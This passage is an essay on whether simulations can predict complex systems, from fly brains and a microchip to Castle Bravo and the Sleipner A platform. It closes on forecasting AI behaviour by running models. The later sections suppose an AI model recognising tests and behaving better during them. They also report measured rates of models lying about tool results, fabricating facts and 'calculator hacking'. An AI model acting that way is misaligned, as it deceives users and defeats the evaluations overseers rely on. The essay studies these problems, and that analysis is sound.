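| 100 hours | 0 °C | 1.1 °C |

For the first few hours, the temperature within each room evens out almost independently of the other room. After that, one thermometer per room is enough. Someone who knew only the two starting averages and the 2% figure could predict the later temperatures about as well as someone with a thermometer in every cubicle and a complete theory of how partitions conduct heat. A chemist can ignore most of what happens inside an atomic nucleus for much the same reason, because the forces within the nucleus are far stronger than those between molecules.

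The example works partly because heat flow evens out small differences, but in some systems small differences grow. *Simon on complexity* (2013), an essay on Simon's view, objects that nonlinear effects make it doubtful that people can separate the influences of connected subsystems. If a temperature difference doubled every hour, a leak of a thousandth of a degree through the thick wall would become about one degree in ten hours, so nobody could treat the rooms as separate for long.

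A weak link between parts can also become strong if something exploits it. The circuit board in Bird and Layzell's experiment was almost separate from a nearby computer until their search produced a circuit that used the radio signal between them. A capable AI might find such links too.

### Overloaded bridges and shared computers

Simon gave two examples that limit his own argument. In normal use, he wrote, a bridge behaves simply as a fairly smooth, level surface for vehicles, and people learn about its materials only when they overload it. Similarly, when an electric motor can reverse as quickly as its task requires, an observer learns only what the task is. When the task requires a faster reversal than the motor can manage, the motor's behaviour begins to reveal its internal structure.

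This makes Simon's argument harder to use for safety. A simulation that represents a bridge as a flat surface will predict ordinary traffic very well but never a collapse. Safety questions are mostly about overloads, so they tend to require more knowledge of the parts than everyday questions do. People also have the least experience with those conditions to check the simulation against.

The other limit comes from time-sharing, which let many people use one large computer at once. People had designed every part of these machines and written all the programs, but they had only fragments of theory to guide them. Most early designs had serious deficiencies, and most predictions of performance were, in Simon's words, "startlingly inaccurate". Engineers had to build the systems, watch what they did, and improve them in stages. Simon thought a theory might have made these experiments unnecessary,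 but he knew of nobody close to the subject who could say what it would have looked like.

A textbook model of a queue shows one way such predictions can go wrong. If jobs arrive at random and vary in length, and the computer is busy a fraction b of the time, the average wait before a job starts is b/(1 − b) times the average job length. The wait is 4 times the average job length when the computer is busy 80% of the time, 9 times at 90%, and 19 times at 95%. A designer who knows the machine perfectly but underestimates how much people will use it by a few per cent can be wrong about the wait by a factor of two. Such errors did little harm, because a slow computer annoys people and the engineers could try again. According to premise 3, some failures of a powerful AI would not allow a second try.

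### How small errors add up

Suppose that the parts are all in the simulation, but each is slightly wrong. Let the result be a product of 100 stages, as when a signal passes through 100 amplifiers in a row, and let every simulated stage be 1% too strong. The result is too high by a factor of

1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7

Now suppose that each stage is equally likely to be 1% too high or 1% too low, independently of the others. Most of the errors cancel. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each stage contributes an error of about 0.01 in one direction or the other. The typical size of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number:

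0.01 × √100 = 0.1

The result is therefore typically wrong by about 10%.

| Stages | Every stage 1% too high | Independent errors of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% too high | about 3% off |
| 100 | 2.7 times too high | about 10% off |
| 1,000 | 21,000 times too high | about a third off |

A tester who checked each stage separately and accepted errors of up to 1% would pass both simulations. Even a shared error much smaller than the random ones can greatly change the result. If every stage has a random error of 1% and a shared error of only 0.1%, the shared error raises the result by about 10% over 100 stages, about as much as the random errors combined typically change it. Over 1,000 stages, the shared error multiplies the result by 2.7.

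In *Faithful simulation* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, considered an AI that scans a person's brain and runs a copy of it. The copy can't match the original exactly because the brain is almost certainly chaotic, so some errors have to be acceptable. Small random errors in how much serotonin the synapses, the junctions between neurons, release may not matter. But if *every* synapse released slightly too much, the simulated person might become a psychopath. Yudkowsky still hoped that checks on small pieces of brain could show that the whole was faithful. In a comment, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suggested testing the whole instead. A model would be adequate if a tester as competent as the modeller found it hard to tell from the original by its inputs and outputs. This would catch a shared error that affects behaviour, but only if the tester has the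 original to compare and tries inputs that reveal the difference.

Many systems do not multiply errors like this. A thermostat corrects them, and a digital circuit restores each signal to fully on or fully off at every stage, so a voltage that is 1% too high at one point makes no difference further along. How precisely someone must know the parts therefore depends on how the parts combine, which is a fact about the whole.

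### The worm and the fly

Brains are a hard test for Simon's claim because neuroscientists have complete wiring diagrams for a few of them but know much less about what each neuron does. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model an emulation if it matches a system's outputs by reproducing their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which may imitate the writer's style convincingly but will probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer's brain would have the memory, or would report that it was missing. If whole brain emulation worked, people could predict what an animal or a person would do by copying the parts of the brain, without a theory of how it thinks.

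The worm *C. elegans*, about a millimetre long, has about 300 neurons. In 1986 White and colleagues published a map of its wiring after a 15-year project in which they traced neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. They combined sections from five animals and recorded about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that affects another, and 600 direct electrical connections.

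Forty years later, no simulation reproduces everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, includes detailed equations for the electric currents in neurons. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, experimenters had measured only a few of the channels that carry those currents, so the project inferred many values from other species. Its simulated worm can crawl but cannot yet learn or follow chemicals to food. A later model, BAAIWorm, connected the simulated senses, neurons and body in a loop, and in 2024 it reproduced the worm's zigzag movement.

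The main problem is that a wiring diagram doesn't show all the ways neurons signal to each other, so more wiring data would not solve it. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how other neurons responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently from what the wiring suggested, because neurons also release substances that spread beyond the synapse. These include neuropeptides, of which the worm's genes encode more than 300.

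The fruit fly has over 400 times as many neurons in its brain, yet a much cruder model of it did surprisingly well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons and treated them all as identical. The voltage v of each neuron follows the equation

dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T

where v_rest is −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and g is the input from other neurons. Without input, the voltage drifts back to rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each time a neuron fires, it changes g in every neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, upward if it excites and downward if it inhibits, and this input then fades within milliseconds. The wiring map gave the number of synapses, and software predicted from the microscope images whether each neuron excites or inhibits.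 Most other values came from earlier work on flies. The researchers were free to choose only the 0.275.

The simulation leaves out the shapes of the neurons, direct electrical connections, long-range neuropeptides and internal states such as hunger. It also leaves out background activity, so no simulated neuron fires until something excites it.

Shiu and colleagues first stimulated the neurons that sense sugar and looked at a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The motor neuron fired in every run, but in only 1 run out of 100 when they shuffled the connection strengths at random, so the result depended on the fly's wiring. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons. That looks like near-decomposability, though most neurons in a model with no background activity will stay silent anyway.

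The researchers then activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and, using light, in live flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 that it predicted would not, 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but this is weak evidence by itself because always guessing "no" would have been right about 92. Always guessing "no" would also have missed all 14 types that cause extension, though, and the model correctly predicted 10 of them. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% matched the experiments, or 84% without this screen.

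The model's unexpected predictions are better evidence than these percentages. Earlier work had suggested that neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that they would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both parts. The model also correctly predicted that certain touch-sensing neurons in the antennae would not strongly excite a neuron involved in grooming, even though they have 78 synapses directly onto it. Someone who looked only at that connection would probably have expected strong excitation.

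The researchers traced several of the model's mistakes to things they had left out. A type of neuron called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, probably by silencing another neuron that inhibits feeding. It had no effect in the model because that other neuron was already silent. The model also failed to predict that a type called Usnea matters for feeding, and an experiment indicated that Usnea works through a neuropeptide.

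This is good evidence for Simon's view that a rough description of the parts can be enough, since it was enough to find which neurons drive a simple movement. The researchers did not expect it to predict how fast each neuron fires, which is a less abstract question. A feeding reflex also passes through only a few neurons in succession, so errors probably had little chance to build up. This also makes the comparison with the worm slightly unfair. Randi and colleagues tested signals between thousands of pairs of neurons, which is harder than predicting whether a proboscis moves.

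### Fly simulations in 2026

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, connected the fly model to a simulated body that walks and grooms itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) says the simulated fly cannot form memories because nothing in it changes with experience. It also gives the fly "91% behavior accuracy", which seems to be the 2024 figure for predictions about neural circuits. Eon's announcement, quoted in Human Progress' *the first multi behavior brain upload*, says the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, which matches the 101 correct answers out of 106. Neither percentage measures how closely the simulated body behaves like a fly.

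In September, the Janelia research campus, Google and partners announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). It covers about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Within days, people online had connected simulated fly brains to video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined how these demonstrations worked and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber demonstration was trained on a single track, could not play others, and made little use of what the fly was supposed to see. When trained components are attached to a brain model, the whole system can perform well even if the brain model contributes very little.

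*科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* ("Scientists use a brain map to predict a virtual fruit fly's movement"), a Chinese-language news report by 许 (2026), describes more careful work from Janelia, where researchers built a model that they presented in November. They connected each of the 96 muscles in a digital fly's legs to the neurons that make it contract, and connected thousands of bristles and other sensors to their neurons. When they prompted the fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in patterns like those in live flies. Activating these neurons while the digital fly walked forward made it turn.

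The same group had earlier helped model the fly's visual system, using its wiring and a guess that the circuit was for detecting motion. After they trained the model to detect moving objects in video, the activity of its neurons matched recordings from real flies. The researchers had not measured how each neuron responds, but the guess and the training supplied much of what the wiring map lacked. This is close to Simon's prediction of white fur, and it required someone to have a correct idea of what part of the system does.

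### A chip that researchers simulated exactly

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much it would help neuroscientists to have every fact about every neuron, by studying a system for which such facts already exist. They used the MOS 6502, a chip from the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the circuits through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and it can run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

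Engineers also understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check whether standard neuroscience methods would recover what the engineers know. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic, and saves the result. A successful analysis would lead towards this description.

In one experiment they disabled the transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of a brain. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, while disabling any of another 186 stopped only one game. Those 186 belong to simple units such as adders, which one game happened to need while starting up and the others did not, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that some of them were "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

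Other methods did little better. The switching of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined had a direct role in setting it. A statistical test of how regions influence one another found some real connections, but missed others and reported some misleading ones. A method that compresses all the activity into a few patterns did pick out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Somebody who already knew how computers work would recognise these, but nobody else could learn from them how the chip computes.

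Jonas and Kording recorded the chip only while the games were starting up, and they deliberately applied the methods in a simple way. They thought that better-designed experiments, such as running one known instruction over and over, would have told them more. The study shows that a complete simulation and unlimited data do not automatically produce an explanation, but given these limits, it does not show that nobody could work out such a chip from its transistors.

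The chip is a clear counterexample to premise 2 if "understanding" means understanding how the whole is organised. Someone who had never heard of a register could run the simulation and predict the next frame of *Space Invaders*. The people who built the simulation needed to know only what a transistor does and how the transistors connect.

An engineer who understands how the chip is organised can predict what it will do with inputs that nobody has tried. The engineer knows that a register on this chip holds one byte, a number from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 gives 0. If a game counts lives in one register, the engineer can predict that the count will return to 0 when a player gains a 256th life, without running the game that far. The person who has only the simulation would not find this out unless they happened to simulate it.

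### Uncertain parts and unknown organisation

A simulated brain can be wrong because its parts are modelled inaccurately. Researchers do not know exactly how each neuron responds, how strong each synapse is, or where the neuropeptides go. Even a small error, if all the synapses share it, could change the behaviour of the whole simulation. Better measurements would make the simulation more accurate.

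A neural network does not have this problem, because its developers have every weight and can copy the network exactly, leaving no 1% error in the parts to compound over 100 layers. In this respect it resembles the chip. Developers can also record everything inside the network and disable any part of it, which is more than neuroscientists can do with any animal.

But engineers designed the chip's registers and adders, so they could tell Jonas and Kording what a correct account would look like. Nobody designed the corresponding units of a trained network, if it has any. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brains, and Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows whether a brain has a hierarchy of modules like a microprocessor's. A language model's neurons have so many connections that the model has no obvious dividing line like the thick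 wall between the two rooms.

Simon's simpler answer applies to a network almost perfectly. The developers know the premises, and a computer works out what follows from them, one input at a time. His answer for poorly understood systems is harder to use because it requires knowing which few properties matter, as an engineer knows that strength matters in a beam. Nobody has a short list of properties, drawn from billions of weights, that determines whether a model will ever reveal a password or help with a weapon. Predicting from goals and surroundings, as with the profit-maximising firm, would require knowing the model's goals, and training rewards good scores without showing developers what goals the resulting model has, if any. The engineer with the chip can say what follows 255 before any game gets there, but an AI's developers can rarely be so definite about an input they have not run.

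## When simulations of engineered systems proved right or wrong

Simon warned that people learn about a bridge's materials only when they overload it. Some systems are too dangerous or expensive to overload as a test, so engineers have to calculate what would happen. Some calculations based on well-studied physics were wrong by a factor of two, while some weather models without physical equations are now more accurate than the official forecasts.

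### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join together. Bravo's fuel contained lithium. When neutrons hit lithium, it can produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Physicists had studied this reaction in lithium-6 since the 1930s, but they knew much less about lithium-7, the more common form, which made up about 60% of the lithium in the bomb.

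The designers at Los Alamos expected the bomb to yield 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. It yielded 15 megatons, the most of any American test.

The usual explanation, which is probably false, is that the designers treated lithium-7 as inert and did not account for the fact that fast neutrons can turn it into tritium too. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about whether courts should stop a risky physics experiment, uses a version of this story to illustrate what can go wrong when a model is incomplete. If the story were true, it would be very useful to a defender of premise 2.

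*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) confirms that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. A paper published on the day of the test gave a figure for one of the ways lithium-7 produces tritium, and by July the Los Alamos estimate for the whole reaction was more than six times as high. But when Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. Livermore, the other American nuclear weapons design laboratory, got similar results with its own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the 1954 calculation got something else wrong, perhaps how materials behave at extreme pressures and temperatures, but they think the real reason may never be fully understood.

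People had therefore found a real gap in the designers' knowledge and wrongly assumed that it explained the failure. The correction also comes from simulations, but the laboratories can check today's codes against decades of test results that Bravo's designers didn't have.

The laboratory had made a more accurate prediction sixteen months earlier. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that the laboratory's designers expected 10 megatons from an experimental device called Mike, which produced 10.4. They had also allowed for a small chance of 50 megatons, so they were less sure of their calculation than the close match suggests.

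They stated an upper limit for Bravo too, telling the military task force eleven days before the test that the yield might be as high as 15 megatons, although they didn't expect it. The task force used the most probable yield to plan how to protect equipment, and the maximum to plan how to protect personnel. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had ordered aircraft to keep a distance based on an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives. As with Hanford's spare fuel channels, the margin covered an error whose cause nobody had identified.

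It didn't protect the islanders. Fallout from Bravo reached the atolls of Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik within hours, and about 665 residents received excessive doses of radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the high yield made the exposure worse but did not cause it, because a cloud's height and shape do not depend strongly on yield. A 7-megaton bomb in the same series produced a cloud that rose to 94,000 feet and was 45 miles wide after ten minutes, not very different from Bravo's.

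The error in Bravo's fallout forecast did more harm than the better-known error in its yield. The forecast was a separate calculation with less evidence behind it. Scientists had scaled up measurements from a far smaller explosion in Nevada. Mike, the only earlier explosion of comparable size, had left puzzlingly little fallout. The task force marked out a sector where it expected dangerous fallout and made sure that no inhabited island lay inside it.

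### The Sleipner A platform

Sleipner A was a Norwegian gas platform designed to stand on a hollow concrete base 110 metres high. The base was a cluster of 24 cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts. Small triangular spaces called tricells lay where the cells met. They were open at the top and filled with water, so a tricell wall next to a dry shaft had to withstand the full water pressure from one side.

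In August 1991 the builders lowered the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck. A tricell wall cracked about 65 metres below the surface, and the pumps couldn't keep up with the leak. All 22 people on board got off. The base sank within 18 minutes and imploded on the way down, at a total cost of about $700 million.

Engineers understood water pressure, steel and concrete well, and the contractor had already built eleven platforms of this type. Its designers calculated the forces with the finite element method, which divides a structure into small blocks called elements, solves equations for the forces at points on each block, and estimates the forces in between. According to OGJ's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991), they used 23,000 elements. Where the wall failed, the calculated shear forces, which push neighbouring parts of a wall in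 opposite directions, were 53% of the correct values.

Engineers check simulations in two ways. *Verification* tests whether the computer solves the chosen equations correctly. *Validation* compares the simulation's predictions with the real system, which can show that the equations were the wrong ones. The Sleipner calculations had both kinds of fault. The elements in the tricell walls were too coarse and too distorted to give an accurate solution, which is a failure of verification. The designers also took the wall's strength from rules in the Norwegian concrete code that overstated how much compression along the wall's length strengthened it. Applying those rules more accurately would not have helped, because they were wrong for this wall.

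Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM*, calculated that by the code's rules the wall should have held until the water was 120 metres deep. It needed to withstand 70 metres, or 105 with a normal safety factor of 1.5. If the forces on the wall grow in proportion to depth, the effect of each mistake is easy to estimate:

| Forces used | Strength used | Depth at which the wall appears to fail |
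|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 65 m |
| Correct | From the concrete code | 120 m |
| 53% of correct | Correct | 65 / 0.53 ≈ 123 m |

Either mistake alone would have let the wall pass. Statoil, the state oil company that ran the project, likewise concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design.

After the accident, researchers at the University of Toronto ran a new simulation of the wall, and their first run predicted failure at 62 metres. Their program used a different theory of how reinforced concrete carries shear, based on extensive laboratory experiments. Accounts of the accident sometimes leave this out and credit only a more careful finite element analysis with smaller elements. The researchers already knew that the wall had failed at about 65 metres, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast would have been, but they had not developed the theory to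 explain this accident.

In *Resonating Cultures*, Wackers (2004) used internal reports and interviews to find out how the design passed its reviews. The designers found the tricell walls too long for their thickness, so they shortened them by filling the corners with concrete. The computer model then had four elements across each wall instead of six, which the designers thought made no difference. Some elements were skewed by 13 or 26 degrees, but the software handbook reported good results for skews of up to 45 degrees. Outside reviewers worried about irregular elements, and the team corrected some but kept those in the tricells, having used similar ones on an earlier platform.

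Wackers concludes that there was "no error" at the time, and that investigators created the errors afterwards by working backwards from the disaster. He makes a good case that none of these choices broke a clear rule. It doesn't follow that nobody could have noticed the wrong result. For a strip of wall one metre high, the total push of the water is the pressure p times the distance L between the wall's ends. By symmetry, each end carries half:

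V = pL/2

This estimate of the shear force V doesn't depend on how engineers divide the wall into elements. A computed value about half that size should have made an engineer suspicious. A professor of marine engineering told Wackers that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen the problem, though that is easier to say in hindsight. Statoil found that the engineers had made few independent checks of the computer's results.

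*Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) recommends that teachers put more emphasis on a basic understanding of structural mechanics. The engineers designed the replacement base by hand, using methods from twenty years earlier, because correcting the software would have taken too long.

The earlier platforms were also less useful as evidence about Sleipner A than they seemed. The tricells on the Gullfaks platforms had closed tops, and operators could lower the water pressure inside them. The designers of Sleipner A saved money by leaving the tops open, and they also made the walls thinner. The earlier platforms had not tested a wall like this under full water pressure.

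### Assessing nuclear weapons without exploding them

The United States has observed a moratorium on nuclear test explosions since 1992, but its weapons are getting older. Each year, the directors of three national laboratories must report whether the weapons are still safe and reliable and whether the country needs to resume testing. The laboratories rely on simulations, experiments on components and data from more than a thousand earlier explosions.

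Since 2001 they have organised this evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, describes it as the main way of certifying the weapons. Eardley (2005), in a report for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, explains the method using "gates", conditions that a weapon must meet to work. For example, a bomb's first stage, the primary, must release enough energy to set off the second.

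Suppose that in some unit of energy, the second stage needs 6, give or take 0.5, and a simulation predicts that the first will release 9, give or take 1. The margin M is the difference between the two best estimates, and the uncertainty U combines the two possible errors:

M = 9 − 6 = 3

U = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5

M/U = 2

A ratio above 1 means that the weapon should still work even if both estimates are wrong by their full stated amounts in the harmful direction. If the two errors are independent, they are unlikely to be at their worst together, so an analyst might instead use U = √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.1, which raises the ratio to 2.7. Suppose that ageing lowers the predicted energy to 8 and raises its uncertainty to 2. Then M is 2, U by simple addition is 2.5, and the ratio is 0.8. The laboratory would have to increase the margin or reduce the uncertainty by studying the ageing parts.

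The National Academies, which advise the government on science, describe the method as an extension of ordinary safety factors. Unlike a safety factor of 1.5, the ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) reflects how well the two numbers behind the factor are known. Knowledge and margin can therefore substitute for each other. The W88 warhead, for example, has a small margin in its primary because its designers wanted a high yield for its weight, so the laboratories have to know its properties more precisely to get the same ratio as for a weapon with a larger margin.

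The ratio of margin to uncertainty is reliable only if the stated uncertainty is accurate. At Sleipner A, an engineer who trusted the code would have calculated a margin of 120 − 70 = 50 metres. If the engineer had put the uncertainty at 10 metres, the ratio would have been a reassuring 5. The wall would still have failed at 65 metres, because the calculated strength was 55 metres too high.

The nuclear weapons assessments are also hard to count as a success. Engineers who simulate a Mars landing find out whether they were right, but nobody has exploded one of these weapons since the moratorium began. Although experiments can confirm predictions about components, the prediction that a whole ageing weapon will work remains untested.

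The policy came into question in autumn 2025, when President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) point out that this department doesn't test nuclear weapons, while the Department of Energy constantly tests them without explosions. Later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary left unclear whether the president meant explosions. Experts quoted in Losey's *Experts* (2025) warned that other countries would respond with their own tests and catch up in nuclear knowledge.

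The order doesn't appear to have led to a nuclear explosion. The National Nuclear Security Administration set off an underground blast in Nevada in September 2026, but NNSA (2026) says it used chemical explosives and was meant to help detect small nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the blast with allegations that China is secretly conducting such tests.

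### Weather forecasts without physical equations

A traditional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how the air in each box will change. A learned weather model is a neural network that developers train on decades of past weather, without programming in the laws of physics. From the current state of the atmosphere, it estimates the state a few hours later, and forecasters feed that estimate back in to predict further ahead.

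Learned models have forecast hurricanes well, and the US National Hurricane Center has used them since 2025. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared Google DeepMind's model with the centre's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted the paths of storms better, by as much as 30% five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well.

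This is a serious problem for the strong form of premise 2, because the model gives useful predictions although nobody can explain in detail how its weights produce them. But physical knowledge helped to create the model. Developers commonly train learned weather models on records in which scientists have used a traditional physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations.

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI weather model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. The researchers trained one version of a model called FourCastNet on all the weather from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without any storms of Category 3 or above (on the hurricane scale of 1 to 5). They then tested both versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

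For strong storms, the version that had never trained on them predicted much weaker ones. Yet the two versions were about equally accurate for the world's weather in general. Someone who looked only at the average score would not have known that one of them would fail in the most dangerous storms.

The researchers also trained versions of the model on data that left out strong storms from just one ocean region, such as the North Atlantic. These versions had some success in forecasting Category 5 storms there, so although the model needed examples of strong storms, they could come from other regions.

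### Whether anyone can validate a simulation

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in a 1994 paper in *Science* that nobody can prove that a simulation of a natural system is correct. Natural systems are open, which means that things outside the model can affect them and that scientists never have all the relevant measurements. Agreement with past observations doesn't prove a simulation correct either, because different models can fit the same observations.

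In a hypothetical room, the heater has always been at setting 2 and it has always been 4 degrees warmer inside than outside. In one model, each heater step adds 1 degree and sunlight adds 2, while in another, each step adds 2 degrees and sunlight adds nothing. Both models fit the record perfectly, but if somebody turns the heater up to 4, the first predicts a difference of 6 degrees and the second predicts 8. More observations at setting 2 would never show which model is right.

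This is a sound argument against *proof*, but people rarely need proof before they use a simulation. The standard engineering definition of validation sets a weaker requirement, which is to determine how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses. Either model of the room is good enough for someone who will always leave the heater at 2. Similarly, people can have good reason to trust a learned weather model for ordinary forecasts but not for storms stronger than any in its training data. Validation of this kind is enough only if people state the intended use and keep to it. The designers of Sleipner A continued to trust methods that had worked on earlier platforms after changing the walls and the pressure on them.

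Validation by results also answers the claim in *The Philosophy and Epistemology of Simulation* (Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich, 2010) that a computer simulation's legitimacy depends on someone understanding at least its underlying equations. Developers understand the arithmetic of a learned weather model, but this arithmetic isn't a theory of the air, and people trust the model because of its record. A simulation based on known laws has an advantage in conditions that past results don't cover, since the laws of motion are the same in a Category 5 storm as in a breeze.

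### Which conditions an AI model meets

These cases suggest that people can trust a simulation more if they know the laws governing the parts that matter, have tested it under similar conditions, and state its uncertainty honestly. Knowledge of the laws and past tests can partly make up for each other. Learned weather models do well without built-in laws when they have plenty of relevant data. Modern weapons codes combine known physics with old test results. Bravo's fallout forecast was weak because scientists had neither a good theory of fallout from such large explosions nor enough measurements of it.

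Stating the uncertainty in the forecast of Bravo's yield gave the task force a reason to keep its people farther away, although it didn't make the forecast more accurate.

Another condition that all the cases meet is that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is modelling it. This is true of concrete, uranium and hurricanes, so these cases offer no evidence about how well simulation works when the system can react to being tested.

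An AI model meets the condition about known laws only in a narrow sense. Its developers can copy its arithmetic exactly, which rules out the kind of numerical error that made the calculated forces for Sleipner wrong. But they have no law that connects its weights to its behaviour, and no exact copy of its surroundings.

Developers have plenty of past tests of AI models in ordinary uses, such as answering questions or writing software. In these uses, a model resembles a learned weather model on a normal day, and developers can reasonably expect it to keep performing about as well. They have far fewer relevant tests for a new model that is more capable than its predecessors, or for one that people give control of something important. Good average scores may be as poor a guide to those situations as FourCastNet's were to Category 5 storms. The result for separate oceans is more encouraging,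 because it suggests that if a dangerous behaviour has already appeared in one setting, developers may be able to learn something about it that applies in others. However, nobody has shown that lessons about AI behaviour carry over as lessons about storms do.

Developers can state how much a test score would vary if they repeated the test with different questions of the same kind. That figure leaves out the error caused by differences between the test and real use, and this error is usually more worrying. A ratio of margin to uncertainty calculated from such scores could therefore look as good as the ratio of 5 at Sleipner A and be just as uninformative.

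An AI model may also recognise when it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Its developers could then measure a large safety margin that exists only during testing.

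## Forecasting an AI's behaviour by running it

Developers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by building it from real conversations. OpenAI did this with Deployment Simulation, a method it announced in June 2026. It is the clearest attempt so far to predict what an AI will do without explaining how it works. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the method's forecasts with what the models did after release.

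### How Deployment Simulation works

The researchers take a real conversation between a user and a model already in use. They pick one of the user's messages at random, keep everything up to and including it, and delete the rest. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. Suppose a user asked the older model to plan a holiday and then to check the price of a flight, and the researchers pick the second message. The unreleased model receives both messages and the older model's holiday plan, and writes its own answer about the flight.

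A model's action depends on its weights and its history. Testers usually have to imitate the history, but here they copy it from a record of real use. Because they stop after one reply, they also don't have to guess how the user would have responded. The copied history still differs slightly from what the new model would encounter, since an older model wrote the earlier replies and people may ask a more capable model for different things. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

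An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers write fixed grading instructions for each kind, and another model, the grader, uses them to label the replies. If it flags 20 replies in 100,000, that rate is the forecast. After the release, the same grader labels real replies using the same instructions, so the forecast and the outcome can be compared. But if the grader misses half of all lies in both sets of replies, the forecast will look accurate even though both numbers are too low.

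The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. It left out business customers and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Some were forbidden content, such as help with violent crime, and the rest were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to be working on a task in the background. The researchers registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April. The model was out by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

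### How accurate the forecasts were

Four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how widely the results varied. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

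Lying about tools, which means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result, became about three times as common. The simulation forecast this increase almost exactly, and the forecast didn't require knowing why GPT-5.4 lied about tools more often. For the last two behaviours, the simulation forecast a fall, but the rates rose.

OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on forbidden content across three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the six cases the difficult prompts got wrong involved extremist content. The prompts had produced no failures of that kind in any of the models, so they could not show a change.

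Counting only the large changes favours the simulation, because a developer doesn't know before the release which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 cases, the score was 20 to 16.

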